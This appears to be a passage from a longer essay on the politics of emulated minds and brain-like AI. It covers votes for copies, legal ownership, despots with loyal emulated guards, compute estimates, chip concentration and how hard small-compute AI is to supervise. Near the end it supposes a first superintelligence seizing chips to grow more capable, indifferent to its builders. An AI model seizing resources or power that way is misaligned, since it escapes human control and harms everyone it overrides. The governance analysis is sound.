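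Either rule could leave almost the whole working population without a say. If a thousand clans had one vote each alongside eight billion humans, all their copies together would have one vote in eight million, even though they might do most of the work and serve as the police. If every copy and every human had one vote, a trillion copies would leave humans with less than 1% of the votes, and the majority could rewrite the property laws that humans depended on. An emulation built from many people's brains would have no single original whose vote it could share.

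The alternative is to limit copying and give everyone who exists a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think we would restrict the practice, perhaps with quotas or by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If we would accept such limits for humans, similar ones for emulated people needn't be unjust.

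Enforcing limits on copying requires inspecting private computers. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed digital inspectors who would report whether a crime is taking place and then forget everything else they saw. This would protect privacy if the inspectors were honest. It wouldn't stop a government from granting copying permits to its supporters, who could then legally outvote everyone else.

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two minds with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. Copies that someone mass-produced illegally might get less political power so that nobody would gain by making them, though this would punish the copies for what their maker did.

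*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* calls some of the propositions too conservative and too anthropomorphic. The criticism has some merit here. A secret ballot, for instance, protects voters from pressure, but anyone with a saved copy of a voter could run it and ask how she meant to vote. Changing the number of votes per clan would not prevent this.

I think a shared vote and a limit on copying would together be safest for the first years. They would stop anyone from winning an election by paying to make many copies quickly. Copies who had lived separate lives for decades would have a strong claim to their own votes, and a constitution would need a way to grant them before the copies decided to take them.

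### What the law would decide about ownership

In the earlier example, ten thousand copies of a dead engineer design weapons for a government on a cloud company's computers. If the law treats the copies as property, whoever owns the file can sell, edit or delete them. If a company owns them and goes bankrupt, its creditors could seize them. Anyone who stole them would be guilty of stealing goods, and the copies could not bring a case themselves.

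If the law treats each copy as a person, the company owns the machines but not the people running on them. The company becomes something like a landlord, and the government becomes an employer. But the company can stop a copy from thinking, which gives it far more power than an ordinary landlord has. Legal personhood would do little to protect the engineer's copies unless they could also move to another computer, or keep running while a court heard a dispute.

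The law might also treat closely related copies partly as a group. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the copies could share some rights and responsibilities, for example over their reputation or intellectual property. They also think the law might have to restrict what a single copy can sell. If one of the engineer's copies sold a duplicate of herself to a competitor, she would be selling the skills that the other 9,999 relied on for income.

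Bostrom and Shulman would require that digital minds capable of informed consent give it before they are put to work. They don't think consent is enough, because one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. A law against making copies serve as soldiers against their will would have the same weakness. It would protect reluctant people, but a ruler could still build an army by copying one willing recruit.

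### Loyal copies and rival groups

Bostrom and Shulman warn that better ways of coordinating people could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow, since they would have less need to satisfy the wider elite or the public. The price of running emulations would limit this at first. Running 10,000 emulated police officers around the clock would cost $3.5 trillion a year at $40,000 an hour each, but about $107 million at $1.22 an hour.

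An early ruler would therefore have to choose a few important posts to fill with copies. Putting copies in charge of the secret police, the communications network and the nuclear weapons might make a coup against him very difficult. Twelve copies would cost about $4.2 billion a year, even at the high price.

Choosing whom to copy would be difficult. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for great care in selecting the first person, because the emulation would begin with that person's values. An ambitious ruler couldn't safely copy himself, since every copy would remember being in charge and might want to rule again. He would need to copy someone who cared most about something other than herself, such as a follower devoted to his cause.

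A ruler whose guards were all copies of one person would depend on that person's character. Suppose he has 1,000 guards and a coup needs most of them. If they are different people, each with an independent 1% chance of joining, about ten will join and the coup will fail. If they are identical copies who all hear the same offer in the same circumstances, there is a 1% chance that nearly all of them will join. Human plotters also have to find out whom they can trust, which is dangerous, whereas the copies would already have a good idea of what the others were thinking.

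A ruler could reset his emulated guards every morning, but someone with a longer memory would have to brief them, and technicians would have to restore them. Those people could overthrow him. He could instead use several clans of guards, each copied from a different person, and have them watch each other, but the clans' leaders could bargain with him, much as generals and party bosses do with rulers now.

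These weaknesses make a ruler with loyal copies less secure than he first appears, but they may not help the public. If his guards, all copies of one woman, overthrew him, they could become the new ruling group.

A ruler would be strongest if emulation arrived suddenly, when computers were already cheap, and if he controlled both the scans and the data centres. He could then replace most of his officials before anyone else had a clan of copies. This would be easier if the copies had no legal right to refuse or leave. A gradual arrival would help his opponents, because human soldiers and officials would still hold some posts while the first copies took over others. His opponents would also benefit if several countries owned the computers and many people held the scans.

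Good computer security would protect small groups from having their emulated people stolen, which is necessary for many rivals to survive. But once a despot had a loyal army of copies, the same security would keep out anyone who hoped to free or persuade them. Security is therefore much more valuable to the public if it comes before power is concentrated.

Having many groups wouldn't guarantee peace or freedom. Each could be a small dictatorship, and they might attack one another to seize computers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that if emulated people lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson expects, a few large bombs could kill them all. A group could protect itself by keeping backups elsewhere, but each backup would give thieves another chance to steal the group's members.

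Bostrom and Shulman propose that several parts of society should jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI police or military force, with active measures to prevent a coup. A country could apply the same rule to emulated forces by requiring, for example, both the courts and the legislature to approve any new copies and any change to their minds. It would have to adopt the rule while human soldiers and officials could still refuse to serve a leader who broke it. That probably means adopting it before emulation exists, since a ruler with reliable engineered AI soldiers wouldn't need to copy anyone.

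## Who could build brain-like AI if it needed little computing power

A ruler with brain-like AI soldiers wouldn't need to copy anyone's brain, so there would be no scans to pay for and no one whose consent to being copied mattered. Power would depend on who knew how to build the AI and who had the chips to run it. A human emulation needs tens of thousands of chips. A brain-like AI might need far fewer, because its developers would only have to match what a brain can do, without preserving anything about a particular person.

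### Enough computing for a brain's work

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any mental task that a human brain can do, assuming that somebody has the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of what the brain's cells do:

1. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a spike reaches each of them about 0.1 to 1 times a second. (A much higher average would use more energy than the brain has.) That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second.
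2. Each arrival raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Allowing up to 100 operations covers complications such as how the effect fades. The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
3. Working out when each of 10¹¹ neurons fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the neuron model. That also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.
4. Learning probably costs no more than the signalling does.
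5. Other signals, such as neuropeptides, add little. They may matter a great deal to behaviour, as they do in the worm, but a program can update slow signals less often.

Rounded to the nearest power of ten, the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

The count could be far too low. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of one detailed model neuron. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might predict the output just as well.

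It could also be far too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers applied the same method to a V100, a graphics chip from 2017. Its 20 billion transistors can each switch a billion times a second, so counting one operation per switch gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Anyone who counts a brain's parts without knowing what they compute could make the same mistake.

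### The gap between doing the work and copying the worker

The detailed emulation in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Most of the gap comes from how often the emulation updates its synapses. It updates every synapse at every time step, which takes 80,000 operations per synapse per second, whereas Carlsmith's figure allows about six. Carlsmith counts synaptic operations only when a spike arrives, and notes that updating every synapse each millisecond would take at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

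Better programming could therefore close part of the gap for emulations too. But Carlsmith considered how to match performance, and explicitly left out whether the system would be conscious or continue a particular person's identity. Someone copying a particular lawyer can't discard whatever doesn't affect legal work, as a developer who just wants a good AI lawyer could.

Carlsmith's figure also assumes that there is enough memory. A program that stored one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, even though a single H100 has an advertised speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. To run on a few chips, a brain-like AI would have to store its information much more compactly than one number per synapse.

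### Discovering, training and running

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Steven Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a brain-like AI at human level and human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He bases this on his own views about what the brain computes. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory has one byte for about every 3,000 synapses in the brain, so he must be assuming that most of the detail in the brain's wiring is unnecessary.

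He expects language models to stop short of superintelligence. The cortex's learning method is still undiscovered, but he thinks a small group that got it to do anything impressive might need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. At $500,000 per researcher per year, 30 person-years would cost $15 million.

That price covers only the last step, though, not the search for the method. Byrnes says people have already spent decades and billions of dollars on that search. Flourish, a company that agrees with him about the brain, has reportedly raised $500 million for its own search, so it also expects finding the method to be expensive.

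He expects training a brain-like AI to take a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a brain-like AI would take about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s running at their advertised speed would finish in about 23 days and cost roughly $11,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Carlsmith's range allows a separate check. Suppose that an AI needs as much experience as a person gets in 20 years, and that H100s run at their advertised speed with no shortage of memory:

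| FLOP/s to match a brain | H100s to run it at human speed | Operations in 20 years | Cost of that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 6 × 10²¹ | $3,500 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 6 × 10²³ | $350,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 6 × 10²⁵ | $35 million |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10²⁹ | $350 billion |

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly estimated in 2025 that a human lifetime's computation is about 3 × 10²³ operations and would cost $200,000, falling to $30,000 within five years. If brain-like AI needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thousands of organisations could afford to train it, but at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training it would take three times as much computation as training GPT-4 did.

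These prices are for a single successful attempt by an AI that learns as efficiently as a child. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games to learn Go, far more than any person could. Researchers would also fail many times before finding a method that worked. A thousand full-length attempts at $350,000 each would cost $350 million, which would exclude most small groups from the search even if they could afford to use the result.

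### Whether a large company would get there first

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the first version of any new method will be inefficient. Developers might first get it working with a thousand times the computation a brain uses. The $350,000 training run would then cost $350 million, and each AI would need 1,000 chips. The commenter expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine an early brain-like method with language models, which would make progress more gradual and favour the companies that own the best models.

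Byrnes replies that he can't see what would hold the new method back for that long. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works. He also expects researchers to make their programs efficient early on, because nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment that could take weeks.

The commenter has the stronger case. Engineers usually get something working before they make it efficient, and a company with a large cluster can test an inefficient version that nobody else has the computing power to run. Language models already contribute to research mathematics, so they may be more than the useful tools Byrnes expects them to be in the search. If they could help find the method, the companies with the most chips could run the most models on the problem.

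### Cheap AI would be hard to supervise

Others might soon be able to use the method, whoever discovered it. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. A school, a small country or a poor city could have its own AI instead of renting one from a large company. People could keep using it even if the company disapproved of them or raised its prices.

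A government would have as much trouble cutting them off as the company would. Emulations that need whole data centres are hard to hide, but Byrnes says ten H100s would be almost impossible to track. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they run would be only slightly helpful. Inspectors couldn't easily find the AI a criminal group was training, or count the AI workers of a company evading a tax.

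He thinks controlling the research would be no easier. The people he considers most dangerous are experimenting with small models and publishing their results openly, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to stop them. He also worries that campaigns against language models could help these researchers, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models either.

Byrnes may be too pessimistic about the period before the method is public. If the first version needed a large cluster, a government that supervised large clusters would have some chance of noticing it. That chance would shrink as the method became more efficient, so supervision would provide only temporary control.

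### A million copies against ten

Low cost would let more people own an AI, but it wouldn't make them equal to the owners of large data centres. The number of AIs that someone can run is the number of chips they have divided by the number each AI needs:

| Chips per AI | AIs for a company with 1,000,000 chips | AIs for a group with 10 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 |
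| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

By the time the AI needs little enough computing power for the small group to run one copy, the company can run 100,000. Further reductions multiply the number of copies each can run by the same factor, so the company can still run 100,000 times as many.

How much that ratio matters depends on what people want the AI for. Ten expert AIs could teach a school's pupils or run a clinic's records just as well if a company elsewhere had a million. They could also help someone make a weapon. But they would be badly outnumbered in a contest over markets, elections or computer security, where the outcome depends on what the other side can do. AI that needs little computing power could therefore make ordinary people much more capable while a small group still controlled most wealth and political decisions.

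A million copies might not do a million times as much, because many jobs don't divide into a million parts. And if a gaming card were enough, the public would already own much of the hardware, since people buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year for desktop computers. Together, the owners could run more AIs than the company, but they would have to cooperate, whereas the company could give all its copies the same instructions.

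The discoverer could also gain an advantage by keeping the method secret. A developer that needs billions of dollars for chips has to show investors a product and sell it. Byrnes points out that cheap training removes that pressure, so a group might reach superintelligence before releasing a product. He estimates that a method would go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less. In that case, a lead of a few months could be decisive, since the first AI could seize chips, use them to become more capable, and then seize more.

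He doesn't expect its owners to benefit, because he thinks that without a breakthrough in making such AI safe, it would be indifferent to people, including those who built it. But he concedes that an AI with that much power might give the power to a particular person or institution, which would be an extreme form of elite dominance.

A simple method would be hard to keep secret. The commenter who doubts a sudden breakthrough says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models. If brain-like AI were similar, one departing employee could remember most of the method. Secrecy is therefore more likely to give the discoverer a head start than a permanent monopoly. How much that head start matters depends on whether Byrnes is right about the speed.

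### What today's concentration says about a different kind of AI

A few large companies already own most of the computing power for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 large AI computers built or planned since 2019. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and about three-quarters of the total was in the United States. Elon Musk's company xAI owned the largest computer at the time, which had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion.

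That concentration would carry over to brain-like AI if it ran on the same chips. If each AI needed one chip, xAI's machine could run 200,000 human-level workers around the clock, equal to about 840,000 people working 40 hours a week. xAI could switch to brain-like AI by changing the software.

The hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on AI would give them less of an advantage if brain-like AI needed little computing power. Much of the money goes on buildings, power supplies and chips, which would still be useful and would help the companies keep their share of the work that AI did. But a newcomer wouldn't have to match that spending to train a first model, as it does with the largest language models, and the spending wouldn't protect the companies from competitors who had a better method.

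Openly released models are a less reliable guide. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. They stay close because several companies choose to publish their models and because researchers everywhere already understand the basic method. Someone who discovered a new method might not publish it, and others would then have to rediscover it. Even a three-month lag could be too long if the first AI improved as fast as Byrnes expects. Open models also only help people who have the hardware to run them.

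### New chips and new suppliers

Neuromorphic chips can use much less electricity than conventional chips on small tasks. If brain-like AI ran well on them, more people could use it. For example, a clinic with an unreliable power supply might be able to run an AI that would otherwise need a data centre.

Current neuromorphic machines are much too small to match a human brain. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and supports up to 128 billion synapses while drawing at most 2,600 watts. Matching a brain with 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 of these machines, drawing up to about 2 megawatts in total. Intel provides its Loihi chips mainly to research partners, so an outsider can't just order the hundreds of thousands of chips needed.

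If brain-like AI worked only on such chips, their makers would decide who got them first. A manufacturer could favour its investors, and a government could restrict exports. Companies with large stocks of graphics chips would lose part of their advantage, but they could afford the biggest orders for the new chips. Access would be wider if several factories could make the chips, which is possible because neuromorphic designs don't always need the most advanced production methods. The SpiNNaker2 chip, for instance, is made on an older type of production line in Dresden.

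Relying on a few makers would at least make supervision easier. A government could require them to record every large sale, which it could not do for the graphics cards people already have at home.
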